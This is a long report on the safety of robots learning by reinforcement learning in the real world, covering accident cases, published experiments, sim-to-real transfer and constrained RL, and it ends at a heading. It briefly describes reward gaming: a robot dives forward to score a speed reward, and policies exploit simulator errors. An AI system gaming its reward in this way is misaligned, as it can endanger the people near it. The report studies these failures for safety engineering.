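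A weak robot can also do harm indirectly, by knocking someone over. A 70 kg person whose centre of mass drops 0.8 m releases the same 550 J as the falling humanoid, and the robot only has to supply the push. A small delivery robot might knock over a frail pedestrian this way. *Lawsuit says Arizona University Employee Struck, Hurt by Food Delivery Robot* (2026) reports an allegation that such a robot injured a 73-year-old woman at work in 2023. A 50 N force limit also offers little protection if the arm can reach a gas tap, because opening the tap takes less force than that.

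The industrial limits are designed for trained workers. ISO (2025) excludes places open to the public from the part of the standard on complete robot installations. An arm that qualifies as low-hazard in a factory could therefore still be too dangerous to train in a kitchen with a toddler.

### Fences and the people inside them

The traditional way to make a strong robot safe is to keep people out of its reach. Behind a locked fence, a powerful arm can damage only itself, its workpieces and its surroundings, so it can do a great deal of trial and error as long as everyone stays outside.

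*작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망* (설, 2026) describes a death at a factory in Goseong, South Korea, on the premises of an affiliate of the food company Ottogi. On 21 September 2026, workers were testing a robotic pallet-loading machine when it developed a fault. They stopped it, dealt with the problem and told everyone to leave the area. Nobody noticed that a contractor's employee in his forties was still inside, tidying the products on a pallet. When the machine started again, it crushed his upper body, and he died four days later. The police and the labour ministry are investigating.

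An older case shows how much the surroundings matter. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes a worker who entered a robot cell in 2018 to adjust a sensor and stayed to check the repair. An arm came down on the worker's head and pushed it onto a fixture, where a probe pierced the skull. In an empty space, the arm might have caused a much milder injury.

Manufacturing Dive reports a similar case, in which a technician is suing Tesla and the robot maker Fanuc for $51 million. He alleges that a robot arm knocked him unconscious in 2023 while he was helping to take it apart.

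All three accounts concern testing, repair or dismantling, when people have a reason to be inside the fence. Three cases can't establish a pattern, and none of the accounts mentions a robot that was learning. But real-world training has more in common with those situations than with routine production, because someone has to put objects back after an episode, free a stuck gripper or replace a broken part, perhaps hundreds of times. A fence protects these people only if the robot can't restart while they are inside. Factories commonly ensure this by having each person who enters lock the power switch off with a personal padlock, and a laboratory that trains robots could easily do the same.

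### Stopping a robot that has to balance

A robot keeps moving for a moment after someone decides to stop it. If that moment lasts half a second, an arm moving at 250 mm/s travels at most 12.5 cm, whereas one moving at 2 m/s can travel a metre. A person holding an emergency stop button is therefore a reasonable safeguard for a slow arm, but may not stop a fast one in time.

Cutting the power to an arm is usually safe because brakes lock the joints and hold the arm in place. But a locked arm can keep a hand trapped, so DGUV requires some way for people to free themselves, such as a switch that releases the brakes. The gripper also has to keep its grip without power, because a 23 kg load that drops one metre releases about 220 J.

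A humanoid is different because its motors must constantly make small corrections to keep it upright. If they lose power, its joints give way and it falls. Its centre of mass can drop 0.8 m in about 0.4 seconds, which leaves a bystander almost no time to step back. An emergency stop that cuts the power at once would release the 550 J that it was meant to protect people from.

Agility Robotics gave its humanoid Digit a different kind of emergency stop. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* explains that a "category 1" stop keeps the motors powered while the machine slows down, then cuts the power. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* adds that the power stays on until the robot can stop without falling over. This works as long as the battery, motors and balancing program all work. If the fault is in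 the balancing, as it often will be while a robot is learning to walk, an emergency stop can't prevent the fall. Trainers can suspend the robot from a harness, but the harness has to be strong enough. In a video last year, a thrashing Unitree H1 brought down the crane that was holding it.

No finished ISO standard covers such machines in factories. According to the ISO proposal for a new one, the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot moving around, and the standard for service robots does not apply to industry. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is for robots that could become unstable without power. In June 2026, ISO still listed it as a committee draft. It will apply only to workplaces that keep the public out, so it won't determine what a humanoid may do in a home. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*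 (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and also found that standards lag behind the technology.

Companies are already developing humanoids to work near people, before the standard is finished. Earlier versions of Agility's Digit had to work behind barriers. *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes Digit 5, which Agility presented in September 2026, as designed to work near people without barriers. When its sensors detect someone, it can move away, stop or sit down. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner.

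Sitting down is sensible because it lets the robot release most of its energy in a controlled way. If a 70 kg humanoid lowers its centre of mass from 0.8 m to 0.3 m, the energy of a later fall shrinks from 550 J to about 206 J. But Digit 5 can lift 50 pounds (23 kg), and Claims Journal notes that legged humanoids are less predictable and riskier near people than similar robots on wheels. Without a fence, Digit's safety depends on noticing people in time, whereas a Class I arm is safe even if nobody has noticed the person next to it.

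### Why "sub-human" is a poor test

None of the measurements so far depends on the robot's skill. Training a humanoid to dance doesn't change its mass or motors, and a Class I arm would still push with no more than 50 N even if it learned to sort screws faster than any person.

The same robot can also be superhuman at one thing and very poor at another. Before a robot competition in Beijing in August 2026, Unitree presented a humanoid that it claimed could outrun Usain Bolt. *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video of a practice run in which it couldn't brake in time after the finish line and hit an electrical box. In another video, which the magazine couldn't independently confirm, a different robot ran into a padded wall, staggered backwards and fell, and its hip broke, giving off sparks. A child can stop after a race, so designers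 who asked only whether these robots had reached the human level would have got different answers for running and stopping.

Unproven claims in a lawsuit against the American company Figure AI suggest how dangerous a commercially useful humanoid could be. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, formerly the company's head of product safety, filed the suit in November 2025. According to Landymore, in *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs*, Gruendel says he measured impacts from the Figure 02 robot at twenty times the threshold of pain and estimated the force at more than twice what it takes to fracture an adult's skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot narrowly missed an employee and cut a quarter-inch-deep gash into a steel refrigerator door. Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance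 and calls the allegations false.

Robots of this model had by then spent 11 months on an assembly line at a BMW plant, though they were not better than people at factory work in general. If Gruendel's measurements are right, an unconstrained policy should never control such a robot within reach of a person, even if the robot's skills are modest.

Skill increases a robot's capacity for damage by widening the range of things it can do with the same motors. A skilled arm next to a gas stove could turn the knob and light the burner on its first attempt, which a clumsy one would probably never do. Force limits don't address this risk, so designers have to consider what is within the robot's reach and reassess the danger as it learns.

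### Damage to property and to the robot

The limits for contact with people do little to protect objects. A push of 50 N won't hurt a hand, but it can crack an egg or ruin a circuit board. Hitting an electrical box is more worrying, since damaged wiring can start a fire that can spread well beyond the robot's reach.

The robot is often the most expensive thing in the room. Each time a 70 kg humanoid falls, its hips, hands and sensors absorb much of the fall's 550 J, and it may fall hundreds of times while learning to walk. In an empty room with padded walls, a locked door and nothing that can burn, the worst likely outcome is a wrecked robot. A well-funded company can accept that risk and train even a strong humanoid from reward alone, but for a student with only one robot, a single bad fall could end the project.

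## How have robots fared when they learned in the real world without safety constraints?

Robots trained without safety constraints have done quite well, judging by the published evidence. Since 2018, researchers have taught small walking robots and robot arms new skills from reward alone, often in less than a day, and have not reported any injuries. But engineers had made nearly all of these robots safer in other ways, such as by limiting how far a joint could turn or laying foam on the floor. These measures seldom appear in descriptions of the learning algorithm, although they prevent much of the harm that a safety constraint would otherwise have to prevent.

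### Walking robots that learned by falling

In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) trained a four-legged robot called Minitaur to walk. To their knowledge, they were the first to do this with deep RL (RL with neural networks) without first training the robot in a simulator. Training took about two hours and 400 attempts of up to ten seconds each. Minitaur then walked at 0.32 m/s and recovered all ten times someone pushed it in tests.

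Minitaur weighs only about 7 kg, according to *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (2020), a follow-up that added a safety constraint. If its body drops 20 cm, it releases about 14 J, a fortieth of the energy of a falling 70 kg humanoid. Haarnoja and colleagues still expected falls to damage it quickly, so they set the motors to respond gently, which lets a leg give way when it hits something. They also smoothed the commands during the first 50 attempts, when the policy's movements were jerkiest, and penalized sudden movements, leaning sideways and folding the front legs under the body in the reward. The algorithm included a constraint only to keep the policy's actions sufficiently random.

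A person had to put the robot back whenever it fell or ran out of space. Its 160,000 commands amount to about 53 minutes of movement, so more than half of the two hours was spent on other things, and someone may have handled the robot hundreds of times. This is fairly harmless with a 7 kg robot whose legs yield, but Haarnoja and colleagues thought bigger robots would need a safety layer, which their system lacked.

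Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022), in *A Walk in the Park*, cut the training time to 20 minutes with a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot of about 12 kg. For the first minute the robot moved at random. After five minutes it was inching forward, and after ten it took large steps but couldn't keep its balance. By 15 minutes it had settled on a more cautious gait and stayed upright. They repeated the training four times on foam tiles, then once each on a mattress, bark mulch, a lawn and a hiking trail, and the robot learned to walk every time.

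The researchers' most important safeguard was to limit how far each joint could turn from its default position, to about 11 degrees either way for one joint in each leg and about 23 degrees for the other two. Early trials on the physical robot also led them to change the default pose to one that caused fewer failures. If the body tilted more than 30 degrees, the attempt ended and a separate policy from earlier research stood the robot up again. The robot wore a protective shell, and people lifted it back whenever it was about to leave the training area.

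The joint limits seem to have both protected the robot and helped it learn. When Smith and colleagues removed them in a simulator, the robot made no progress. This makes it hard to say how a less restricted robot would have fared, since it might never have learned to walk. But with the limits, the robot can barely bend its legs, so it can't discover any skill that requires more movement.

One early mistake by Smith and colleagues was to reward the A1 for speed in whatever direction its body pointed. Toppling onto its head therefore scored well, and the robot dived forward. They fixed this by measuring speed along the ground instead. Because the robot was small, they could find the error by watching it happen without much risk. A heavy humanoid with the same reward would have hit the floor with over ten times the energy, possibly with someone standing in front of it.

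In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) gave an A1 a harder task. It started on its back and had to roll over, stand up and walk, with no separate policy to help it up. It rolled over within five minutes, stood up about 20 minutes later and was walking after an hour. The researchers then knocked it over repeatedly with a large pole. Within another ten minutes, it learned to withstand light pushes and to get up quickly after hard ones.

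The robot could learn from so little experience because it also learned a world model, a neural network that predicts the results of actions. It trained its policy mostly on these predictions, where falls do no damage. Even so, Wu and colleagues filtered out rapid changes in the motor commands, fitted the robot with a protective shell, and moved it by hand when it reached the edge of the training area. For comparison, they trained the robot with a standard algorithm that had no world model. It learned only to roll over, and its legs locked together, so the researchers had to free them.

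### Arms that practised for hours or months

An arm bolted to a bench can't fall, so it can practise for much longer. In *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018), seven industrial arms learned to pick objects out of bins. Each arm received a reward of 1 for lifting an object and lost 0.05 for each step. Over four months, the arms made 580,000 attempts in about 800 robot-hours. After 28,000 more, the final policy succeeded 96% of the time with objects it had never encountered, compared with 78% for an earlier method.

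The arms often ran at night and on weekends with nobody there. In the later stages of training, they took a random action 20% of the time, which is the simple kind of exploration that Hubinger considered safe on average in a safe environment. The engineers had made the environment safe beforehand. Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain how the system worked:

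- A program compared each possible action with a geometric model of the arm and its surroundings. It rejected any that would take the arm outside the space above the bin.
- The engineers could also limit the arm's speed.
- The model didn't include the loose objects in the bin. Experiments of this kind therefore relied on an arm that yielded on contact, a force sensor at the wrist that stopped it, or both.

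The policy didn't need to learn these limits. If the force sensor stopped a movement early, the learning algorithm recorded an action that had less effect than usual.

Kalashnikov and colleagues also started the arms with a simple program instead of random movements. The program lowered the open gripper at a random spot, closed it and raised it again. It succeeded in 15–30% of attempts and supplied the first data. The learned policy took over only once it could succeed half the time. The safeguards made the arms somewhat worse at the task, because some small objects rolled into corners of the bin that the arms weren't allowed to reach.

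Long training also wears out equipment. Ibarz and colleagues found that the performance of one grasping policy dropped by 5% after as few as 800 grasps because the gripper fingers had worn. A policy that was safe with new parts may therefore behave differently a few days later.

Wu and colleagues trained two arms with the same world-model method they had used for walking. A UR5, an industrial arm, learned to move balls between two bins in eight hours, and a cheaper arm learned to move a soft object in ten. Both came close to the speed of a person operating the arm by remote control. But the UR5 could move only within and above the bins, and its policy could command vertical movement only while the gripper held something. The gripper also opened automatically above the correct bin. This setup left a bad policy few ways to ram the arm into the table.

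The cheaper arm shows a danger of continued learning. Wu and colleagues had trained it after dark, and its performance collapsed when the sun rose and cast strong light across the scene. It took about five hours to recover. This was only a nuisance because the arm was handling a soft toy and a plastic bin. If a strong arm working next to people got worse in the same way, the limits on its movement would have to protect them until it had relearned the task.

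### Improving a policy that already works

Many recent projects start from human demonstrations rather than random movements. One is HIL-SERL, which Luo and colleagues used to teach a robot to insert memory cards. A person stood by and prevented many of the mistakes that a safety constraint would discourage.

*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* replaces this person with a program called AutoSERL. The program compares the position of the robot's hand with a short stretch of a single demonstrated path, and this stretch moves forward along the path as the attempt continues. If the hand strays more than 2 cm from the stretch, the program steers it back to within 5 mm. If the arm makes no progress for 20 steps near the point of contact, the program moves it to a safe position and replays part of the demonstration. In most of the experiments, the program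 permanently stopped making these corrections once the arm had completed the task with fewer than ten of them.

AutoSERL succeeded in all 50 tests on each of its six tasks, after 8 to 45 minutes of training per task. The tasks included inserting a USB plug, hanging up a spoon and opening a drawer. SERL, the method it builds on, had 20 demonstrations per task but nobody to intervene. With the same training time, it inserted the USB plug in 20 of 50 tests and succeeded in at most 6 of 50 on any other task. HIL-SERL learned to insert the USB plug slightly faster than AutoSERL, but took 70 minutes to learn to hang up a spoon, compared with 35 for AutoSERL.

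The arm had very little room to move. For the two insertion tasks, the hand could move 3 cm to either side and within a vertical range of 17 cm, a volume of about 0.6 litres. It could tilt by little more than half a degree, and each action moved it by at most about a centimetre. An arm confined like this can damage a plug or a socket, but it can't swing into someone standing beside the table.

The rules can also cause problems. When the researchers kept the rule that steered the arm back to the path but removed the recovery rule, AutoSERL did worse than SERL, apparently because the steering sometimes brought the arm close to getting stuck. The rules depend only on the arm's position, so they can't distinguish a jammed plug from a trapped finger. If a finger blocked the path, the program might back the arm off and then replay the same movement into the finger, unless the arm's own safety system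 intervened.

In June 2026, Humanoid, a company that builds robots for factories and warehouses, described a system that trains for days at a time. Humanoid's *KinetIQ Ascend* starts with a large policy that has learned to imitate human operators, then improves it by RL on a physical robot with two arms. The company tested it on three jobs:

| Task | Robot time | Success rate | Items per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
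| Picking metal rings from a bin and putting them on a conveyor table | 5 days | 60% to 67% of grasps | 291 to 412 |
| Picking up a bottle and handing it to a person | 3 days | 80% to 98% | up 85% |
| Lifting a tote with both arms | 4 days | 78% to 99% | 122 to 279 |

The gains in the table are all measured against the old policy under the same conditions, which makes them more credible than a comparison before and after training. Workplace conditions change over several days, so Humanoid kept running the old policy in about 10% of episodes. In one run, the average reward rose from 0.6 to 0.75, but the old policy's reward rose just as much, so the increase did not come from training.

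Humanoid is also unusually open about the strain on its robots, describing collisions and large forces as routine and saying that preventing breakage is a major part of its RL work. The arms yield when they touch something unexpected. If the force at the wrist exceeds a threshold, the robot stops and plays its recent commands backwards to withdraw the arm quickly.

The force stop also ends the episode, so the robot loses any reward it could still have earned. In Humanoid, stops became less frequent as training continued, which suggests that the policy learned to avoid them. But losing the remaining reward is a weaker deterrent than a cost limit. A robot that has fumbled a grasp and is running out of time has little reward left to lose, so it has almost no incentive to avoid pushing too hard.

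In one training run, the company Humanoid deliberately raised its robot's speed by a quarter, waited for the policy to recover, and then raised it to one and a half times the original, which gave the arm 2.25 times its original kinetic energy. The first increase cut the average reward from about 0.8 to 0.4 before it recovered, and the second had a similar effect. The robot therefore performed worst just after it had become more dangerous. This may be acceptable in a laboratory, but the company also plans to let robots keep learning at customers' sites.

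### How unconstrained were these robots?

None of these projects set a separate limit on cost, so by the usual definition they all used unconstrained RL. A stricter definition would require that the policy can send any command to the motors, with nothing to restrict the robot and nobody ready to step in. Only one of these robots seems to have come close to meeting it, and that robot was the least dangerous of them.

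Wu and colleagues trained a Sphero Ollie, a small wheeled toy robot, to drive to a fixed spot. It learned this within two hours. After every 100 steps, a series of strong random motor commands moved it to a new starting position. Their account of the experiment mentions no filter, shell or force limit, and a toy of that size hardly needs them.

For the other robots, engineers restricted beforehand which mistakes were possible, then let the algorithm make those. Like the weak motors of a Class I arm, these safeguards work from the first random command, which is a great advantage over a safety constraint that the robot may violate while it learns.

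Such limits work only if someone knows where the danger is. Engineers at a grasping station could confine the arm to a box above the bin because everything it needed was inside. A robot that tidies a kitchen has to reach the knives, the stove and the places where people stand, so no box could cover its work and exclude the hazards. Ibarz and colleagues call the approach very restrictive and recommend it mainly for tasks such as grasping, where little in the surroundings moves.

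People were also an important safeguard. According to Ibarz and colleagues, in most robot-learning experiments up to 2021, one person closely monitored one robot and could stop it in an unsafe situation. The success of those experiments therefore partly reflects the attention of researchers who knew the robot well and expected it to misbehave. A customer with ten robots and other work to do would probably react more slowly.

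This record supports the claim that robots can safely learn from reward alone when their worst mistakes would do little harm. It offers much less support for the broader claim that today's robots are too unskilled to need constraints. The engineers who ran these experiments kept people safe by using light robots, or by making heavier ones gentle or confining them, rather than by relying on the robots' lack of skill.

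### Missing failures

Published papers are a poor guide to how often learning robots break things, partly because a researcher whose only robot breaks on the first day usually has no result to publish. Reporting is also uneven. Wu and colleagues marked the walking robot's falls on a graph, but Smith and colleagues gave no total for their robot's falls, and Humanoid didn't say how many parts it had broken. Most of the evidence comes from passing remarks. For example, Haarnoja and colleagues mentioned that they often ran into hardware and communication errors, and Wu and colleagues warned that many hours of learning cause wear that may require repairs.

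Researchers also avoid the experiments most likely to go wrong. Thananjeyan (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Safe Sets*, notes that many impressive RL results exist only in simulation because unsafe behaviour can damage a real robot's surroundings. Smith and colleagues' comparison of nine walking experiments fits this explanation. All six that trained a robot in the real world used a Minitaur or an A1. The two that used ANYmal, a larger robot, trained it entirely in simulation, though saving time was another reason. We can't infer from this record that a large robot would have learned safely, because hardly anyone has trained one in the real world.

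Even a perfect record would cover too little time to rule out serious accidents. Together, these robots trained for roughly 1,100 hours, assuming that Humanoid's 12 days were continuous. If an event hasn't happened in n hours, we can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 3/n per hour. After 1,100 hours without an injury, the rate could therefore still be as high as one injury every 370 hours. The new standard for industrial robots sets a limit about 6,000 times lower for dangerous failures in safety functions. To demonstrate an injury rate that low by experience alone, the robots would have to run for about 6.8 million hours, or roughly 770 years, without hurting anyone. Even then, the result would apply only if the policy stayed the same throughout, and a robot's policy changes as it learns.

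## Can the dangerous part of the learning be moved out of the real world?

Much of it can. Designers can let a robot make its early mistakes in a simulator, start it off with human demonstrations, or ask people to judge hypothetical behaviour before the robot tries anything. Simulation has largely replaced real trial and error for walking. It works less well for handling objects, and worst where people are involved.

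### Simulation followed by transfer

A simulated humanoid can fall over a million times without hurting anyone. But it learns the simulator's physics, and a policy that balances perfectly there may slip on a real floor. Engineers can't measure every difference between the simulator and the real world, so they commonly use domain randomisation, which means varying the simulated conditions at random so that the policy has to work in all of them.

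Wu, Nal and colleagues (2024), in *Learn to Teach*, trained Agility's humanoid Digit to walk this way:

1. They built a detailed digital model of the robot, which was a large part of the work.
2. They randomly varied the friction, the gravity, the robot's mass and its starting position, and gave it random pushes.
3. They ran 4,096 simulated robots at once and added noise to the sensor readings.
4. They made the ground harder as the policy improved, with slopes of up to 40 degrees.
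5. They ran the finished policy on the real robot without any further training.

The algorithm looks for the policy π with the highest average reward, E_μ[J_R(π, μ)], over all sets of conditions μ. If the simulated floor always has a friction coefficient of 0.8, the policy may learn a long stride that slips on a real floor with a coefficient of 0.5. If the simulated friction varies between 0.3 and 1.2, that stride often ends in a simulated fall, so the policy learns a safer one. As long as the real floor's friction is within that range, the floor is like one of the variations seen in training.

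The real robot can't sense friction directly, so Wu, Nal and colleagues trained two policies together. A "teacher" learned by RL with access to the exact simulated conditions, including the shape of the ground. A "student" learned to imitate the teacher from noisy sensor readings alone, and was then used on the real robot.

Training took about 300 million steps. At 50 steps per second, that is 69 days of movement, but each of the 4,096 simulated robots moved for only 24 minutes. The real Digit then walked on gravel, wet grass and sand, which it had never encountered in training. It also crossed a whiteboard covered in poppy seeds, where Agility's own controller failed. The robot could still lose its balance on soft or irregular ground. Georgia Tech (2026) reported that the lead researcher was surprised by how well the method worked.

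Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar approach for Figure 02, the humanoid in Gruendel's lawsuit. The company simulated thousands of robots with different physical properties, made them trip and slip, shoved them, and rewarded a human-like gait. It collected years of simulated experience in a few hours. On the real robot, a fast controller corrected errors in the motors' torque. Ten robots then walked with the same neural network and no individual tuning, and none had to learn by trial and error near people. But the company acknowledges that a policy trained in simulation is guaranteed to work only on the simulated robots.

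Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI's S1 Learns Soccer* (2026) describes a more ambitious project by Skild AI, which develops a general model for controlling robots. The model, S1, first learned drills such as dribbling and kicking, each with its own reward and a human movement to follow. It then played against recent versions of itself for more than 140 years of simulated time, with the objective of scoring goals. Skild says S1 can now play against a person in the real world, but by late September 2026 the company hadn't published the details of how it transferred the model from simulation to a physical robot.

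Even if a robot does its falling in a simulator during training, the finished policy can still hurt people. S1 learned to tackle by playing against simulated robots, and a reward for scoring goals doesn't discourage kicking a person.

Simulation makes real-world testing more informative if engineers freeze the policy after simulated training, because every hour of testing is then evidence about the policy they will use.

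### Starting from human demonstrations

RL can also start from a policy that has learned to imitate people, as it did on Humanoid's two-armed robot. People typically operate the arm by remote control, and a neural network learns to predict which action they took in each state.

The weakness is that the examples cover only the states that competent people get into. Suppose a policy makes a mistake at one step in 1,000. If it always recovers at once, an attempt of 500 steps averages half a bad step. But a mistake may take the arm somewhere no demonstrator went. The policy then has no example of how to get back, and every later step may be bad too. In the worst case, the expected number of bad steps is about 0.001 × (500 + 499 + … + 1), or 125. An attempt twice as long would have about four times as many.

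One remedy, called DAgger, lets the learner act and has a teacher show what it should have done in the states it reaches. Wu, Nal and colleagues needed DAgger to get reasonable results when they trained a student after its teacher, which is the conventional order. But the learner has to get into bad states before the teacher can correct it. That is harmless in a simulator, whereas on a real arm it brings back some of the mistakes that the demonstrations were meant to avoid.

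Demonstrators may also know things that the robot can't perceive. An operator who sees a colleague's hand behind a workpiece will steer the robot around the hand. If the robot's camera doesn't show the hand, the robot learns only that the path sometimes bends.

Even if a robot imitates its operator well, later RL can undo the behavior that made it safe. An operator may slow down near a technician's hand, but the recording doesn't include the reason. If slowing down delays the reward, RL will tend to remove the slowdown. During exploration, the robot also tries actions that nobody demonstrated, such as pressing harder. Designers could skip RL, but in Luo and colleagues' experiments, imitation alone did much worse than RL at seating a memory card.

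Owain Evans, who worked on *Trial without Error*, thought that starting from imitation was safe only if the imitation was perfect. In the slides *Safe RL + Human Intervention*, he gave this as one reason for having a person block catastrophic actions. The standard is too strict for an arm inserting a plug, where a small deviation might bend a pin, but about right for an arm that passes within a centimetre of someone's eye.

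### Asking people about imagined behaviour

A person can often recognise a dangerous action without seeing anyone carry it out. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) uses this in ReQueST, a training method developed at Berkeley and DeepMind. One neural network, the dynamics model, learns from existing data to predict what each action will lead to. ReQueST uses it to generate imagined behaviour, and a person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these labels. When the person is satisfied with the reward model's predictions, the agent starts to act, using the dynamics model to predict the results of its actions and the reward model to score them.

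Most randomly imagined behaviour would be a waste of the person's time, so the program looks for four types:

- behaviour on which several versions of the reward model disagree
- behaviour with the highest predicted reward, which exposes bad actions that the model mistakes for good ones
- behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, which provides examples of danger
- behaviour unlike anything the person has labelled so far

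The program searches for the sequence τ that maximises J(τ) + λ log p(τ), where J measures how well the sequence fits one of the four types and p is its probability according to the dynamics model. The designers choose λ. A small value gives informative but possibly absurd scenes, and a large one keeps them realistic. For the factory arm, the program might generate a video of the arm sweeping toward a technician's hand, which the technician would mark as unsafe.

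Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on a simple two-dimensional map. During training, the agent started in the corner near its goal, far from a trap, but in the test it started next to the trap. Agents that had learned from actual movements in the training environment never found out about the trap and failed 75% of the time. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe position without visiting any during reward learning. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) reports that the ReQueST agent never crashed.

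This was an easy test because the labels came from simulated users and were always correct. The dynamics model also learned from random exploration, which could itself cause accidents on a real robot.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) addressed both problems. To provide data for the dynamics model, twenty people each spent eight hours exploring a simulated 3D arena while trying not to fall off its edge. The judgments came from two labelling jobs that took ten hours in total. The resulting agent ate two of the three apples in the arena on average. An agent trained by ordinary RL ate all three, but even in the best case it fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to.

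ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events during training, all of them mistakes by the people exploring. When Rahtz and colleagues retrained the agent on data without these mistakes, it was about as safe as before. It didn't need examples of falls, presumably because people had marked positions close to the edge as bad.

ReQueST won't work if there is no warning before the harm. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where a safe state becomes unsafe almost instantly. Practising with plastic cups would help only if what the robot learns carries over to porcelain ones. People also have to recognise the danger, which may be too hard with a very capable agent. Rahtz and colleagues left using ReQueST on a physical robot to future work.

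### What simulators leave out

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) surveys the differences between simulators and reality. Real materials deform under pressure, and friction changes with speed, but simulators often model contact as rigid objects touching at single points. Real motors respond late, battery voltage drops under load, and gears wear out. A policy can also exploit errors in the simulator to earn rewards it could not earn in reality. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that transferring such a policy to a real robot can endanger the robot and anyone nearby.

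Their transfer method therefore includes real-world tests, after which engineers adjust the simulator and retrain the policy. The usual measure of success is the performance gap, the difference between a policy's reward in simulation and its reward in reality. A small gap doesn't show that the policy is safe, because the reward may not penalize harm to people.

If the policy needs to adapt after transfer, some of the danger returns. *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer* (Held, McCarthy and colleagues, 2017) proposed starting the real arm with weak motors and allowing more force as the predicted risk falls. It sets the torque limit, the most turning force a joint may apply, to D/p, where D is the expected damage the designers accept and p is the predicted chance that the arm will break a safety rule. If D is 1, the limit is 2 units when p is 50% and 20 units when p is 5%. This assumes that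 damage is proportional to torque, which is doubtful if the arm holds a knife. The method also wouldn't suit a humanoid, which would collapse if its motors were too weak.

People are especially hard to simulate because their behaviour depends on what the robot does. Modelling their responses requires recordings of them with a robot that already behaves sensibly, but training such a robot requires the model. In *i-Sim2Real*, Abeyruwan, Graesser and colleagues (2022) tackled this problem with an industrial arm that plays table tennis. They recorded a person hitting balls with no robot playing, trained a policy in simulation on similar balls, and let it continue learning in real games with the person. They used recordings of these games to improve the simulated player, then repeated the process. After three rounds, the robot kept up rallies of 22 hits on average and 150 at best.

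The simulated player was just 16 numbers giving the range of positions, speeds and landing points of the ball. That was enough because the person stood at the other end of a table and affected the robot only through the ball. A robot that helps someone out of bed would need a model of how the person moves, grips and panics, and the first real trials would put the robot in direct contact with the person.

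### How the 2019 forecast turned out

In November 2019, Ray and colleagues predicted that RL training would shift to the real world for very complex systems and for problems centred on interaction with people, because good simulators for these would be hard to build.

There has been no such shift for locomotion. The humanoids from Figure and Georgia Tech learned to walk entirely in simulation. Skild AI's *One Model, Any Scenario* describes another that used its cameras to walk through parks and climb fire escapes it had never seen. More athletic movements can be harder to transfer to a real robot. CMU Robotics Institute's *New Framework From CMU, NVIDIA Enables Stiff Humanoids To Move With Agility* reports that real physics didn't match the researchers' simulation, and that their method has a second stage of training. But walking on gravel involves nobody else, so success in learning it in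 simulation isn't evidence against what Ray and colleagues said about people.

The record for manipulation is mixed. *Scalable Sim-to-Real Learning for General-Purpose Humanoid Skills* (He, 2026) describes humanoids that learned in simulation to open a variety of real doors. But companies still rely on real data. Skild trains its model in simulation first and then refines it with small amounts of data from real robots, according to AAP's *Skild AI Expands Generalized Robot Intelligence Across Industries*. The Rundown AI (2026) reports that Generalist, another robotics company, reached a success rate of 83% after adding five minutes of data on the task.

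Much of this real data comes from people operating robots, which is far less dangerous than letting the robots explore. Companies and researchers also use real-world RL, as Humanoid did with its metal rings, but often to improve a policy that already works. So the forecast was right that manipulation would need real-world experience, but most of the early mistakes can happen elsewhere.

The forecast was mainly about interaction with people, and it looks strongest there. The table tennis robot needed real games with people, but one project isn't enough evidence that the whole field has shifted.

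As of 2026, a robot can learn to walk without real-world trial and error, although engineers still have to test the result. Learning to handle cables, cloth or tightly fitting parts often requires some, but a weak arm on a bench can do it with little risk of damage. Real-world trial and error is needed most for tasks that depend on how people react, such as handing over a heavy tool or lifting a patient. Designers can't put a fence between the robot and the person in those tasks, so they need another way to limit harm while the robot learns.

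## What does a limit on average cost achieve during training?

The usual way to limit harm within RL is to cap the robot's average cost. A cap can make unsafe events much rarer over a whole training run. But the robot may exceed the cap while still learning, and a single catastrophe may barely change the average.

### The constrained Markov decision process

Most research on constrained RL models the problem as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards, the probability of starting in each state, and the probability that a given action leads from one state to another. "Markov" means that this last probability depends only on the current state and action. A CMDP adds one or more costs, each with its own limit, and the goal is still to maximize reward, but within those limits.

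Designers can limit different harms separately by giving each its own cost and limit. For example, they might allow an arm to scrape a motherboard for an average of two steps per episode, but to touch a person for an average of only 0.001 steps. Even if the arm never scrapes the board, its limit on touching people stays the same.

If there are only a few states and the designers know all the probabilities, a computer can calculate the best policy exactly. A robot with cameras has far too many states for that, and nobody knows the probabilities, so the algorithm has to estimate both reward and cost from the robot's own attempts.

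The simpler alternative is to subtract a fixed penalty for each unsafe event, but the right penalty can be very hard to find. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) tested this approach on a simulated four-legged robot that was rewarded for running in a wide circle but was supposed to stay inside a narrower zone. With a penalty of 1, the robot earned its reward but incurred enormous costs. With a penalty of 5, it avoided the costs but never learned to earn any reward. Designers can keep trying values between 1 and 5 in a simulator, but on a physical robot every wrong guess means another training run with more accidents.

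### The Lagrangian method

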